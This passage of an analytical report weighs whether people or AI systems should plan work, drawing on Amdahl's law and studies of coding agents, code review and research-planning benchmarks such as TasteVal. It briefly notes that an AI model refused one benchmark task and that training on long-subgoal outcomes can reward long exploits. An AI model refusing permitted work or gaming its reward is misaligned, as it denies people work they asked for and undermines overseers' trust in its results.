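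The averages don't show some large differences. On one set of database questions, Gemini 3 Flash answered 84.5% correctly with a full plan and 69.1% step by step. When a search failed, the step-by-step version often repeated it unchanged. On the Wikipedia questions, however, Qwen3-235B did better step by step, scoring 61.5% against 51.7% with a full plan.

Both studies drew questions from some of the same datasets, and their results are consistent. A complete plan makes the agent consider the route before the first step, and a search that returns nothing shows immediately that the plan needs changing. In the cost formula, $T$ is a few seconds and $K$ is zero. Otani and colleagues limit their conclusion to well-defined data tasks and say that step-by-step planning may still be better for exploratory work. A full plan would also be riskier where a wrong step can return plausible results, as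 work on a wrong drug target can for years.

### The time a human planner takes

How often the planner has to step in matters much more when the planner is a person. Suppose a project has 20 subgoals that must be done in order. Each takes an AI worker one hour, and a person needs four hours to read the last result and set the next subgoal. The project takes 20 × (1 + 4) = 100 hours. If the AI becomes ten times faster, the project still takes 20 × (0.1 + 4) = 82 hours, and no further increase in the AI's speed could bring it below 80.

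This is an example of Amdahl's law, named after the computer architect Gene Amdahl, who applied the reasoning to computers with many processors. Let $f$ be the share of the original time that the AI's work takes, and let $s$ be how many times faster the AI becomes. The human share, $1-f$, stays the same and the AI's share shrinks to $f/s$, so the whole project speeds up by a factor of

$$S = \frac{1}{(1-f) + f/s}$$

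With $f$ = 0.2 and $s$ = 10, $S$ is 1/(0.8 + 0.02), or about 1.22. As $s$ grows, $S$ approaches $1/(1-f)$, which is 1.25.

An AI planner that needed six minutes per subgoal would finish the same project in four hours. Keeping the person as planner therefore adds 78 hours, even if the person's choices are as good as the AI's. That delay may not matter for a museum catalogue, but it could matter a great deal in a cyberattack.

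Running several projects at once barely helps, because the person is already busy for 80 of the 100 hours. If they never had to wait for the AI, they could set 25 subgoals in those 100 hours instead of 20. Hiring more planners lets a company run more projects, but each project still has to wait for its own decisions. A person could set the next subgoal before the last result arrives, but that result might make the new subgoal pointless.

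### How large should a subgoal be?

The person can save far more time by setting fewer, larger subgoals. The table divides the same 20 hours of AI work in different ways. It assumes that the person takes four hours to set a subgoal of any size and that the AI makes the remaining choices almost instantly.

| Subgoals set by the person | Choices left to the AI | Total time | Total time with an AI ten times faster |
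|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0 | 100 hours | 82 hours |
| 10 | 10 | 60 hours | 42 hours |
| 5 | 15 | 40 hours | 22 hours |
| 1 | 19 | 24 hours | 6 hours |

With a single subgoal, the faster AI finishes in 6 hours instead of 82, but it makes 19 of the 20 choices. The project's quality also improves if the AI plans better than the person, and drops if it plans worse.

With larger subgoals, a mistake can also go unnoticed for longer. If the mistake is reversible, this can matter little. Suppose three out of four attempts at the single large subgoal fail, and the person notices each failure and restarts the AI. The project then takes four attempts on average, or 24 hours, which is still far less than 82 hours. Frequent checks make sense when AI work is expensive or slow, but when it is fast, starting again can take less time than checking often.

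Restarting can't undo a failed attempt that deletes a customer database or gives a patient the wrong dose. It would therefore be sensible to end a subgoal just before each irreversible action, even if this makes the subgoals very uneven in length. An AI worker could spend days preparing a change to a payment system on a copy of the data, and a person would approve the plan before the worker changed any real accounts.

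Subgoal length also affects safety, because training an AI on the final results of 20-hour subgoals brings back some of the incentive for long exploits that MONA removes.

The person could also write the whole list of subgoals in advance and step in only when one fails, as in the experiment by Otani and colleagues. If three of the four hours per subgoal are spent catching up with the latest results, writing the list without those results takes 20 hours. The fast AI needs two more, and three interruptions of four hours each bring the total to 34. The person still sets every goal, and the work takes less than half as long. But the method works only if failures are obvious, because the person isn't called in when the AI completes a badly chosen subgoal.

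## Software engineering: writing code and deciding what to build

Software looks like an easy case for human-directed AI because automated tests catch many mistakes within minutes and developers can reverse most changes. Many people also regard routine engineering as execution-bound, because someone has already reported the bug or requested the feature and only the coding remains.

The swap tests on software fixes don't really support that view, since a better planner helped at least as much as a better executor. But the plans in these tests are technical. When Thangarajah and colleagues had the executor plan for itself, for example, it wrote up to eight repair steps before changing any code. The customer who reported the bug would consider working out those steps part of the execution.

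AI systems already do much of this technical planning. According to The Decoder's *Cursor's agent swarm suggests cheaper models can handle most coding*, the coding company Cursor uses its strongest models to break a goal into tasks and cheaper models to carry them out. It keeps planning and coding entirely separate, mainly so that each agent has less to keep track of. The decisions left to people are then mostly about what the software should do.

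### What users of a coding agent decide

Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) shows how people and AI divide decisions in practice. It covers about 400,000 sessions by about 235,000 people using Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, between October 2025 and April 2026. An AI model read each session and listed the meaningful decisions. Planning meant the same as above, and execution covered choices such as which files to change, what code to write and which commands to run.

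On average, users made about 70% of the planning decisions and 20% of the execution decisions. This is close to human-directed AI, although Claude still made almost a third of the planning decisions. A typical session had about four exchanges, and Claude took around ten actions per instruction, such as reading a file or running a command.

The model also rated each user from novice to expert at the task itself, which is different from skill at coding. An accountant who has never used Python can count as an expert by telling Claude exactly which rules a bookkeeping script must enforce and spotting the case it gets wrong. A session counted as a "verified success" if the model judged that the user had achieved their aim and that the session contained hard evidence of it, such as passing tests.

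| Outcome | Novice | Intermediate to expert |
|---|---|---|
| Verified success | 15% | 28–33% |
| At least partial success | 77% | 91–92% |
| At least partial success after running into trouble | 60% | 80–81% |
| Gave up after running into trouble | 19% | 5–7% |

These figures compare sessions with the same kind of work, estimated value, month and subject, and separate software professionals from other users. Going from novice to intermediate raises verified success by at least 13 percentage points, while going from intermediate to expert adds at most about 5. Users therefore seem to get most of the benefit of expertise by reaching an intermediate level. This is probably because the user mainly needs to state the goal correctly and recognise a wrong result, and deeper expertise often concerns details that the agent handles anyway.

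Knowing how to code made surprisingly little difference. In sessions that produced code, people in software jobs reached verified success 34% of the time, compared with 29% for everyone else. Managers did slightly better than the software professionals.

If the benefit of expertise keeps levelling off, an AI that planned better than an expert would add only a few points on tasks like these. This is an extrapolation, because Anthropic didn't compare human planners with AI planners, and the published results don't show whether sessions went better when Claude made more of the planning decisions.

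The link between expertise and success may also be weaker than it looks, because the same kind of AI model rated both from the same transcript. One sign of expertise was that the user corrected Claude more often than Claude corrected the user, so a session that went badly could make its user look like a novice. Experts may also ask for tests more often, and tests produce the hard evidence that verified success requires. Similarly, Anthropic suspects that managers may just be more likely to confirm that they got what they wanted. Tasks also weren't randomly assigned, so experts may have chosen better-defined ones within each category.

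Other studies suggest that experience matters more. Utrecht University's *Productivity of AI use in software coding not equal among users* describes an analysis of 30 million contributions by about 160,000 programmers. By the end of 2024, less experienced programmers used AI the most, but experienced ones got the productivity gains. RDEL's *What skills become most valuable when developers work with AI agents?* summarises a study of Cursor in which developers with 6.6 more years of experience accepted the agent's code 6% more often. Experience improves both coding and judgement, so neither result shows which was responsible. The tools of 2024 also left much more of the coding to the user than today's do.

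Anthropic also couldn't see what happened to the code afterwards, so a session counts as a success if Claude builds the app the user wanted to build, even if nobody wants to use it.

### How much of the extra code becomes software?

In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) measured how far the gains from AI carry through to finished software. They studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. They compared each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active developer from a year earlier and measured the difference 21 to 30 weeks after adoption.

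The tools fall into three generations: autocomplete, agents that write code alongside the developer, and agents that work alone. The second column of the table gives the combined effect of all three generations, and the third column gives the effect of autocomplete by itself. A commit is a saved set of changes, and a pull request is a proposed change that other developers can review before it joins the main code.

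| Measure of output | All tools | Autocomplete only | Model's prediction for autocomplete |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lines of code changed | 17.3 times | +228% | (starting point) |
| Files changed | 3.9 times | +51% | +54% |
| Commits | 2.8 times | +36% | +30% |
| Pull requests | 2.5 times | +11% | +19% |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times | +14% | +13% |
| Releases | 1.3 times | +10% | +9% |

Commits rose by 180% but releases by only 30%. Demirer and colleagues explain the pattern with a model in which every stage combines the output of the stage before it with human effort. If the earlier stage produces $A$ times as much and the human effort stays the same, the next stage produces

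$$G = \big[\theta A^{\rho} + (1-\theta)\big]^{1/\rho}, \qquad \rho = \frac{\sigma-1}{\sigma}$$

times as much. Here $\theta$ is the percentage by which a stage's output grows when its input grows by 1%, and $\sigma$ measures how easily extra input can replace human effort. The values that best fit the autocomplete results are $\theta = 0.75$ and $\sigma = 0.25$, which make $\rho$ equal to −3. The last column of the table comes from applying the formula five times, starting with 3.28 times as many lines.

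With these values, even an unlimited supply of code would raise the output of the next stage by only 59%, and of the stage after that by 32%. As in Amdahl's law and Kremer's O-ring model, the slowest or weakest part of the process limits the benefit of improving the others. The gains from agents exceeded the formula's predictions at several stages, apparently because agents can also do some of the work there, such as opening pull requests. The gap between code and releases may therefore shrink as AI takes over more of the process.

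The formula fits equally well whatever the human effort consists of, so it can't show whether reviewing code or choosing products is slowing the work. A count of releases also misses growth in what each release contains. A team that triples the number of features in its monthly updates still has twelve releases a year.

Demirer and colleagues also looked at whether people use the additional software. Apple's App Store gained between 30,000 and 50,000 new apps a month from 2023 to early 2025, and about 100,000 a month by April 2026. But total use of new apps in their first three months did not rise, measured by ratings on Apple's store and by downloads on Google's app store and the Chrome store. The share of new Apple apps with fewer than ten ratings after three months rose from 79% to 86%. These data leave out software that companies build for themselves or sell to other companies, where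 many of the gains might be.

### What holds back the rest

#### Review

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studies a customer-support software company where reviewers were under strain. The company had 802 developers over the study period. In June 2025, its chief technology officer asked them to double their merged pull requests within a year by using AI. The average active developer went from 21 pull requests a month in early 2025 to 44 in April 2026. The paper attributes roughly a 1.5-fold increase to AI, after allowing for company-wide changes.

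Total pull requests tripled while the number of reviewers grew by only half, so each reviewer handled about twice as many. Pull requests written by AI also took about 20% longer to go from first human review to merge. The company handled the increase partly through this extra human work but mostly by shifting review to AI. The share of pull requests reviewed by AI rose from 19% to 84%, while the share that received a written comment from a human reviewer fell from 39% to 21%.

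The share of changes that developers later reversed did not rise, so quality probably didn't collapse. That measure can miss bugs that take months to appear and code that becomes hard to maintain. The shift also matters for oversight, because people can set every task and still know little about what the AI workers did.

*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) reports a similar pattern in open-source AI projects at 224 organisations. People reviewed about 80% of pull requests that showed no sign of AI use. The share was typically about 8 percentage points lower for pull requests that did show signs of it, and below 30% for developers running fleets of agents. Some of this reflects who uses AI. People reviewed only about 50% of the fleet developers' pull requests even before agents arrived, and the 8-point gap disappears after weighting by contributor.

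Code review can explain some of the drop between pull requests and releases. It explains the flat use of new apps less well, because someone who builds an app alone can publish it without a colleague reading the code.

#### Coordination

At the customer-support company, AI raised output by 44% in code repositories created since 2022 but by only 12% in older ones, an increase too small to distinguish from chance. Changes to old code tend to affect more people and more parts of the system, so developers have more to check and agree on. But the newer repositories also used more modern technology, which AI may handle better.

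#### Demand and the choice of product

People have limited time for apps. If their total use stays fixed, doubling the number of new apps halves the average use of each one, even if the new apps are as good as the old. Users also need time to find new software, and the data end in early 2026, barely a year after the first widely used coding agents appeared.

Poor choices of what to build could produce the same pattern. When an app takes a weekend instead of six months, people build ideas they would have rejected before. In the selection model above, more options of the same quality should produce more hits. Since total use stayed flat, either the added ideas were worse, their creators didn't develop them far enough, or users' attention ran out.

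The first possibility would make app development look planning-bound. But if attention is the limit, better choices mostly help one company win users from another. Demirer and colleagues can't separate these explanations. Neither they nor He and colleagues ran the experiment that could, which would vary the choice of product while keeping the coding and marketing the same. Review and coordination probably explain much of the shortfall in releases, while demand and product choice better explain the shortfall in use.

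### Which skills gain value as tools improve?

Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb (2025), in *The Economics of Bicycles for the Mind*, offer an economic model of why planning might matter more when execution takes little effort. In the model, a worker improves a product step by step, using three skills: opportunity judgment (noticing something worth improving), implementation skill (making the improvement) and payoff judgment (choosing the right action once the facts are known). A developer might notice that customers abandon the payment page, write a shorter form, and then decide correctly whether to release it.

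In the simplest version, the worker spots an improvement with probability $\gamma$, gains a net value $M$ from making it, and then looks for another. The process ends the first time the worker fails to spot one. The expected total value is

$$V = \frac{\gamma M}{1-\gamma}$$

Suppose a better tool doubles $M$ from 1 to 2. A worker with $\gamma = 0.5$ goes from 1 point to 2, while a worker with $\gamma = 0.9$ goes from 9 to 18. The tool adds nine times as much for the worker who is better at spotting opportunities, so this skill becomes more valuable as tools improve.

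Implementation skill loses value. In one worked version of the model, the value of each improvement is

$$M = \frac{\alpha^2 \Delta^2 s}{4} + \frac{q}{s}$$

where $\alpha$ is payoff judgment, $\Delta$ is what a successful improvement is worth, $s$ is implementation skill and $q$ is the quality of the tool. The last term is the tool's contribution, which is twice as large for a worker with half the skill. This fits the finding by Demirer and colleagues that AI raised the output of less active developers by a larger percentage, though activity is only a rough sign of skill.

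Payoff judgment is less certain to gain value from a better tool. It does so only if the tool makes success more likely, and the tool may not, because people put in less effort when they have help. In the version above, the tool's help and the drop in effort cancel out, so a better tool doesn't change how much $\alpha$ matters.

Agrawal and colleagues cite a case from science that fits the model. After Microsoft's Kinect sensor gave researchers cheap machine vision, specialists in machine vision published less, while generalists who could spot uses for it benefited.

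Opportunity judgment and payoff judgment both count as planning in human-directed AI. The model therefore supports the view that results depend more on the plan as AI workers improve, as in the laboratory example. It doesn't show that people should keep doing the planning. Agrawal and colleagues conclude that better tools can make full automation less attractive, but this rests on their assumptions that designers must fix an automated system's judgment in advance and that this judgment can at best equal a person's.

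Without that assumption, the same formula leads to the opposite recommendation. If an AI spotted improvements with probability 0.95 and a person with probability 0.9, the totals would be $19M$ and $9M$. Keeping the person as planner would lower the total by 10 points when $M$ is 1 and by 20 points when a better tool raises $M$ to 2. A small gap between planners can have a large effect on the total when each opportunity leads to the next.

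### Is deciding what to build the new bottleneck?

Andrew Ng, a computer scientist and co-founder of the education company Coursera, argues in his 2025 letter *How to Get Through the Product Management Bottleneck* that deciding what to build has become the bottleneck now that code is cheaper to produce, especially in early-stage projects. In *Product is the bottleneck*, Johnson describes the same change at the travel company Tern, where engineers now build so fast that they have to wait for judgement calls about the product. *The Bottleneck Moved*, a 2026 blog post, predicts that the engineers who do best will treat deciding what to build as part of their job.

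In the May 2026 talk *The Future of Software Engineering*, Ng estimated that many companies used to have one product manager for every seven or eight engineers, and that some teams now have one for every two engineers or even one per engineer. Ng finds that a single person who can do both jobs works fastest. A possible reason is that, in the model by Agrawal and colleagues, specialists who have to consult each other lose time and may also put in less effort.

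A bottleneck in this sense is a delay, which is different from work being planning-bound. If a product manager spends a week choosing between two equally good features, everyone waits for the decision, but a coin toss would give an equally good result. An AI planner could remove the delay without improving the choice.

How much AI speeds up coding determines whether product decisions cause the longest delay. In slides for a Stanford course, Ng guessed that AI makes prototypes about ten times faster to build, but speeds up writing and maintaining production software by only about 50%. If a project used to need two weeks of product decisions and eight weeks of engineering, a tenfold speed-up cuts engineering to less than a week, and the decisions then take 71% of the total time. With a 50% speed-up, engineering still takes more than five weeks, or 73% of the total. Product decisions are therefore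 much more likely to be the main delay for start-ups testing ideas than for a bank maintaining its payment system.

Several findings count against a general version of the claim. At the customer-support company, pull requests for new features roughly doubled per developer, so it had not run out of things to build, and the clearest queue was for code review. In the 2026 talk, Ng added design, legal approval, marketing and sales to the list of bottlenecks. A month of legal checks is tolerable after three months of coding but not after one day of it. Ng also said that reviewing code by hand holds teams up.

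The bottleneck may predate agents that can build an app from a short description. Autocomplete tools in 2022 raised the number of lines changed by 228% but releases by only 10%, which suggests that writing code was not the only constraint even then.

When code takes little time to write, planning can also become less important. A team that can build 20 prototypes, as Ng's slides recommend, doesn't have to guess which one users will like. If the product has enough users for A/B tests, the team can measure which one they like best. Ng's letter describes a disagreement within Ng's team over which of four features users would prefer. The team surveyed about 1,000 people, and the results contradicted Ng's expectation. Ng still prefers to use such data to improve a product manager's intuition, because running a survey before every decision takes too long.

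### Where human-set tasks cost little, and where they may cost more

People can probably keep setting tasks such as bug fixes, small features and internal tools with little loss. They usually know what they want better than an AI does, and they find out quickly if they get something else. For the accountant with the bookkeeping script, for example, the planner gap may well be negative. The main condition is that the AI worker makes the technical choices within the task. A person who insisted on choosing every file and function would add hours of delay and often choose worse than the AI.

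The disadvantage may be greater for software architecture, which covers how to divide a system into parts and where to keep its data. A design that works for a thousand customers can fail with a million, and developers may not find out for years. The customer-support company had about 6.5 million lines of code in more than 1,000 repositories, far more than any engineer could keep in mind. An AI that can search all of it might foresee conflicts that people miss.

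With faster coding, more code will depend on a bad design before anyone notices the flaw, but AI workers can also rewrite that code with less effort. Moving live customer data to a new design remains risky even when the code is easy to rewrite. It may therefore make sense to let AI systems propose and compare designs while people decide, although the swap tests with reviewers suggest that human approval won't improve a plan much if the AI is the better planner.

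Product direction probably depends even more on the plan, since good engineering can't make up for building a product that nobody needs. The planner gap is much harder to estimate. Product managers can talk to customers and notice needs that aren't in any database, while an AI can read every support request and every review of a competing product. None of the studies above compares the two. A fair test would give both the same information and budget, have the same coding agents build what each one chooses, and count each product's users a year later.

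## Research: choosing problems, designing experiments and running them

Planning research means guessing which questions have useful answers and which methods will find them, because a researcher doesn't know what the experiments will show. A customer who orders a payment page, by comparison, knows roughly what it should do.

Research has four main parts. A team might decide that language models should get better at Zulu (choosing a problem), plan to train small models on different selections of Zulu text (designing experiments), write the code and train the models (running them), and then decide whether a slightly higher score is a real improvement (interpreting the results). Running experiments is execution, and the other three parts are planning. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) defines research taste as skill at the three planning parts.

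### Running experiments

Having a human plan the research does not directly hurt the execution of experiments, because AI workers run them either way. These workers have improved quickly. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes a test the company gives each new model. The model must make code that trains a small AI system run as fast as possible while still passing correctness checks. Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times faster in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times faster in April 2026. A skilled researcher needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times faster.

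These multiples depend on how much the starting code can be improved. The test also involves some planning, since the model chooses which changes to try. Still, Anthropic reports that running an experiment now takes almost no human time, although it does use computing power. Researchers in that position can think of far more experiments than their chips can run, so their results depend more on which ones they pick.

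### Designing experiments

TasteVal comes close to measuring how much is lost when a human does the planning at this stage. The planner, either a person or an AI model, describes each experiment in words. A coding agent then writes the code, runs it on a single H100 (a powerful Nvidia chip) and reports the results. The agent is always Claude Opus 4.8, and nobody tells it whether a person or a model wrote the instructions. Planners can't run code. A second AI model rejects instructions that contain code or are so vague that the agent would have to make research decisions.

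Jaffe and Sherburn wrote eight tasks and keep them secret so future models can't learn the answers. The tasks include choosing training text, modelling human preferences and protecting models against hostile prompts. A published example, which they didn't use in the benchmark, asks the planner to select 500 million tokens from about 5 billion tokens of raw web text in nine languages. The goal is for a small model trained on the selection to predict new text well in all nine. The pool has 1.47 billion tokens of Chinese but only 12 million of Zulu, and every language counts equally. A planner has to decide, for example, how often to repeat the Zulu pages and how strictly to filter out spam.

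Each run ends after 40 hours of computing on the chip or 120 hours in total. Time spent thinking doesn't count towards the 40 hours. After an experiment, the planner sees a score on one set of data, but the final result comes from a separate set that the planner never sees.

The 24 human experts had recently worked at organisations such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. They were paid to read up on their topic for 4 to 16 hours beforehand and couldn't use AI to plan. At least two experts attempted each task, and the best attempt became the baseline. Each of the 20 AI models normally attempted each task six times.

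#### How the compute multiplier works

The main measure, the compute multiplier, shows how efficiently a planner uses computing time. Two runs rarely end on the same score, so Jaffe and Sherburn compare them at the lower of the two final scores, $s$:

$$M = \frac{h_{\text{expert}}(s)}{h_{\text{model}}(s)}$$

Here $h(s)$ is the GPU hours (hours of computing on the chip) needed to reach $s$. The weaker run counts as having used all 40 hours. If a model needs 20 hours to match the expert's final score, its multiplier is 40/20 = 2. If the expert needs 10 hours to match the model's final score, the multiplier is 10/40 = 0.25. The published figure is the geometric mean over runs and tasks. For models much older or newer than the expert baseline, the comparison uses a reference model of similar age as an intermediate.

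A second measure uses only the final score, not speed, on a scale where a deliberately simple solution scores 0 and the best expert scores 1.

| Planner | Compute multiplier (95% interval) | Final score (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 2.30 (1.15–4.37) | 1.14 (1.01–1.31) |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 1.72 (0.75–3.70) | 1.09 (0.91–1.29) |
| GPT-6 Astra | 1.60 (0.77–3.02) | 1.13 (0.94–1.32) |
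| Claude Opus 5.0 | 1.29 (0.69–2.33) | 1.11 (0.91–1.35) |
| Best expert on each task | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.84 (0.45–1.78) | 1.01 (0.80–1.37) |
| GPT-5 | 0.12 (0.06–0.21) | 0.53 (0.22–0.73) |

Choosing the best expert over Opus 5.5 lowers the final score by 0.14, about 12% of the AI's score. The difference looks much larger in computing time, because the AI reaches the expert's final score in roughly 17 hours instead of 40. Both figures can be right if extra computing brings diminishing returns. If the score grows with computing time to the power 0.16, doubling the time raises the score by only 12%, and a planner who uses the time 2.3 times as efficiently scores 14% higher. The difference in final score matters more to a laboratory with a fixed budget, while the hours saved matter more to one that needs a given result quickly.

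The choice of measure also affects how fast the gap seems to grow. Since December 2025, the compute multiplier of the leading models has doubled about every 3 months, while their final scores have doubled only about every 15 months.

The intervals are wide because there are only eight tasks and the multipliers differ greatly between them. Opus 5.5 refused one task, but its result is nearly the same when everyone is compared on the other seven. There is fairly good evidence that the best model plans this kind of work better than the best of a few experts, but the size of its lead is very uncertain.

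#### Was the comparison fair to the experts?

The baseline favours people in one respect, because it takes the best human attempt at each task but averages the AI's attempts. These numbers therefore understate how much a laboratory with a typical expert would lose.

On the other hand, the experts had little practice with this worker. The monitoring model rejected an average of 5.6 experiments per run in the expert baseline, usually because a person's instructions left something out, and only 0.5 for Opus 5.5. The experts learned quickly, and their rejection rate fell by 69% between the first and last ten GPU hours. Rejected experiments used no computing time, so they probably didn't lower the scores much.

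The difference in price is much clearer. An average run cost $282 with Opus 5.5 and $9,123 with an expert, including the expert's pay at $119 an hour. Some of the saving could pay for more planning by the AI. Jaffe and Sherburn made Opus 5.0 write at least 200,000 tokens between experiments, unless the current experiment finished first. Its compute multiplier rose by a factor of 1.38 (95% interval 0.86–2.18), and its cost rose by 53%.

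#### Does separating the planner from the worker do any harm?

When humans direct AI, someone has to put each plan into words for a worker that can't ask many questions, which could lose information. Opus 4.8's multiplier was 0.84 when it planned for a separate copy and 0.80 when it planned and executed the work itself. The ratio between the two could plausibly range from 0.69 to 1.67, so a moderate loss from handing over the plan is still possible. Doing both jobs itself cost about half as much per run.

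#### What happens without a score to aim at?

Real research seldom comes with a reliable score after every experiment. Jaffe and Sherburn rewrote four tasks so that the planner knew a hidden score existed but not how it worked. On these tasks, Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54, and the older Opus 4.5's fell from 0.14 to 0.06. With only four tasks, neither drop is statistically significant.

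The 0.54 compares a model that couldn't see the score with experts who could. Experts would presumably also do worse without it. Nobody has yet shown whether the AI keeps its lead when planners have to invent their own measure of progress, as they more often do in research.

#### Few new ideas from anyone

The models succeeded mostly by combining known methods. Jaffe and Sherburn had an AI model sort 540 final submissions by originality. It classed none as "invented", the category for work with at least one component that did not exist in the literature. They also found no invented experiments among about 1,600 others from the most successful runs.

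The experts didn't invent anything either. Of their submissions, 20% tuned a known method, 72% combined known methods and 8% changed one. So the result isn't evidence that people are better at original work. Such work may just take more than 40 hours of computing. But the lack of inventions means we can't use TasteVal to measure how much a project that needs a new idea loses by having a human planner.

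### Interpreting results and choosing the next step

People still seem to be better than AI at deciding whether a result is real. In the TasteVal runs that Jaffe and Sherburn reviewed, the strongest experts first repeated an experiment to see how much the score varied by chance, and later ignored any single improvement smaller than that variation. Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment.

This matters because the best of many useless changes can look good by chance. If chance moves scores by a standard deviation of 1 point and a planner tries 20 changes that do nothing, the best one will appear to help by about 1.9 points. A person who checks the AI's conclusions for this mistake could improve the result. The models did well overall despite this weakness, perhaps because keeping a change that only seemed to help usually does no harm.

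Anthropic tested how well Claude models choose the next step in research. It took sessions from January to March 2026 in which its researchers worked with Claude on open-ended problems, such as finding out why a training run kept crashing, and picked 129 moments when the researcher took a detour. Claude models saw only the work up to that point and suggested what to do next. Another Claude model, which could see how the session turned out, then judged whether the AI's suggestion or the researcher's was better. It judged Opus 4.5's suggestion better in 51% of comparisons and Mythos Preview's better in 64%.

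These percentages overstate how well the models compare with researchers in general, because the sample included only moments when the researcher had gone wrong. Anthropic ran the same test on 127 moments when the researcher's next step was already strong, and the models' suggestions won only about 20% of the time. At these rates, the AI would win most comparisons only if researchers went wrong at more than about two thirds of decisions.

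However, a planner can lose most comparisons and still save time. Suppose one decision in ten is a detour that wastes five hours, and the AI avoids 64% of these detours. At the other nine, its step is worse 80% of the time, wasting ten minutes each time. Over ten decisions, the AI saves an average of 3.2 hours and loses 1.2, although it wins only about a quarter of the comparisons. Anthropic didn't report how much time was at stake, so the test doesn't show which planner would finish sooner. The best use of this ability might be to give researchers a second opinion, provided they can tell good warnings from bad ones.

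### Choosing the problem

The plan may matter most when choosing the problem, but the planner gap is also hardest to measure there. Jaffe and Sherburn set all eight problems in TasteVal themselves. Other tests of research judgement, such as TastyBench from December 2025, have models rank finished papers. The outcomes are then available, but a model may have read about them in training.

*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested judgement of research proposals that nobody had carried out. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals on AI safety in response to 45 questions, such as what research would help when defences do well on a benchmark but fail against new attacks. Ten safety researchers with six months to four years of experience scored the proposals from 1 to 5. They then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores.

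To get clear-cut cases, Baig and colleagues kept only the 92 pairs of proposals where one researcher was strongly confident and had scored them at least two points apart. The scores of other researchers, who had not taken part in the same discussion, matched that researcher's preference 77% of the time. The best model, Claude Fable 5, matched it 60% of the time, and almost all the others were close to the 50% expected from guessing.

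Claude Opus 5 was among the models near chance, although it was roughly level with the experts at designing experiments in TasteVal. It may be good at one part of research taste and poor at another. But the benchmark is also small, with a margin of error of about 10 points for each model, and some of the errors occurred because models paid too much attention to how well a proposal answered its question, despite instructions not to. On the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions, Fable 5 scored 69%. *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas* (2026) cites a similar bias in paper reviews, where models give too much weight to technical validity and too little to novelty.

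#### Why agreeing with experts isn't the same as being right

Nobody carried out the proposals, so the "correct" answer in each pair is the one a researcher preferred. If the researchers' preferences were right 60% of the time, a planner with perfect foresight would agree with them in 60% of cases, the same rate as Fable 5. A model that copied the researchers' mistakes would score higher. A test like this can show that a model has learned to imitate expert judgement, but not that its judgement is better than the experts'.

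The researchers' agreement with each other gives a rough idea of how good their judgement might be. If each of two researchers is right with probability $a$, and their errors are independent, they agree with probability

$$a^2 + (1-a)^2$$

Agreement of 77% then corresponds to being right about 87% of the time. Before the discussions and the filtering, agreement was only 53%, which corresponds to about 62% accuracy. Researchers who read the same papers probably share some mistakes, so the true accuracy is probably lower. Expert judgement of ordinary proposals may therefore not be much better than guessing.

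Baig and colleagues rely on human judgement because many safety questions, such as how future systems will behave, have no better standard to check answers against. A model that predicted that judgement well could still save researchers time by giving them quick feedback on their proposals.

#### An older experiment that carried out the ideas

Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025), in *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, checked research ideas against results. They randomly assigned each of 43 recruited researchers an idea about language models. Human experts had written 19 of the ideas and Claude 3.5 Sonnet had generated the other 24. Each researcher spent about 100 hours on the project, wasn't allowed to change the core method, and wrote up the results in a short paper. Reviewers who didn't know where the ideas came from then scored the papers from 1 to 10. Other reviewers had already scored the ideas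 without seeing any results.

| Average score | Human ideas, before | Human ideas, after | AI ideas, before | AI ideas, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.9 | 4.9 | 5.8 | 4.7 |
| Excitement | 4.4 | 4.5 | 5.7 | 3.9 |
| Effectiveness | 4.8 | 4.8 | 6.0 | 4.1 |
| Overall | 4.6 | 4.0 | 5.4 | 3.4 |

The AI's ideas scored higher than the human ideas on paper, but their scores then fell significantly more, and the final difference was small enough to be due to chance. Claude 3.5 Sonnet is now very old, so the comparison is mainly of historical interest.

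The finding about the reviewers is less dated. Their scores for an idea were mostly weak predictors of its scores after the work was done. For the AI's ideas, higher excitement scores beforehand even went with somewhat lower ones afterwards. In the selection formula, this means the reviewers had low predictive validity, so people asked to approve an AI's research plans would probably not catch many of the bad ones.

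#### How much does the choice matter?

Anthropic writes that Claude still has large gaps in its judgement about which goals to choose. It also argues that AI research rarely depends on brilliant choices. Major new ideas such as the Transformer, the design behind current language models, arrive years apart. In between, researchers mostly make something larger, see what breaks and fix it.

If that is right, AI research is less sensitive to the choice of problem than drug discovery, where a wrong target can waste years. But that description may understate the choices, because a team has to decide which of many broken things to fix first. Measuring how much AI research loses by having a human planner would require an experiment like the one by Si and colleagues, with current models and projects long enough for a poor choice of problem to affect the results.

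### How specific should people's directions be?

A person who chooses the problem can also suggest how to approach it. An experiment at Anthropic shows that a vague suggestion can help a lot and a detailed one can get in the way. Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, gave a team of AI agents a problem that resembles people supervising an AI smarter than themselves: how to train a strong model using only the labels of a weaker one. They measured success by the performance gap recovered (PGR):

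$$\text{PGR} = \frac{\text{strong model's result} - \text{weak teacher's result}}{\text{result with correct labels} - \text{weak teacher's result}}$$

A PGR of 0 means the strong model does no better than its teacher, and 1 means it does as well as if it had learned from correct answers. Two human researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods and reached 0.23. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 reached 0.97 in five days and about 800 combined hours of work, at a cost of roughly $18,000. This comparison isn't a swap test, because the agents worked far more hours than the people.

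In *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), Anthropic gave each agent a different and deliberately vague starting point. One agent was told to consider tools for looking inside a model, for example, and another to consider giving some training examples more weight. Without these directions, the agents soon settled on similar ideas and reached a PGR of somewhat under 0.7. A few sentences of direction therefore added around 0.3, more than the human researchers' own methods had achieved.

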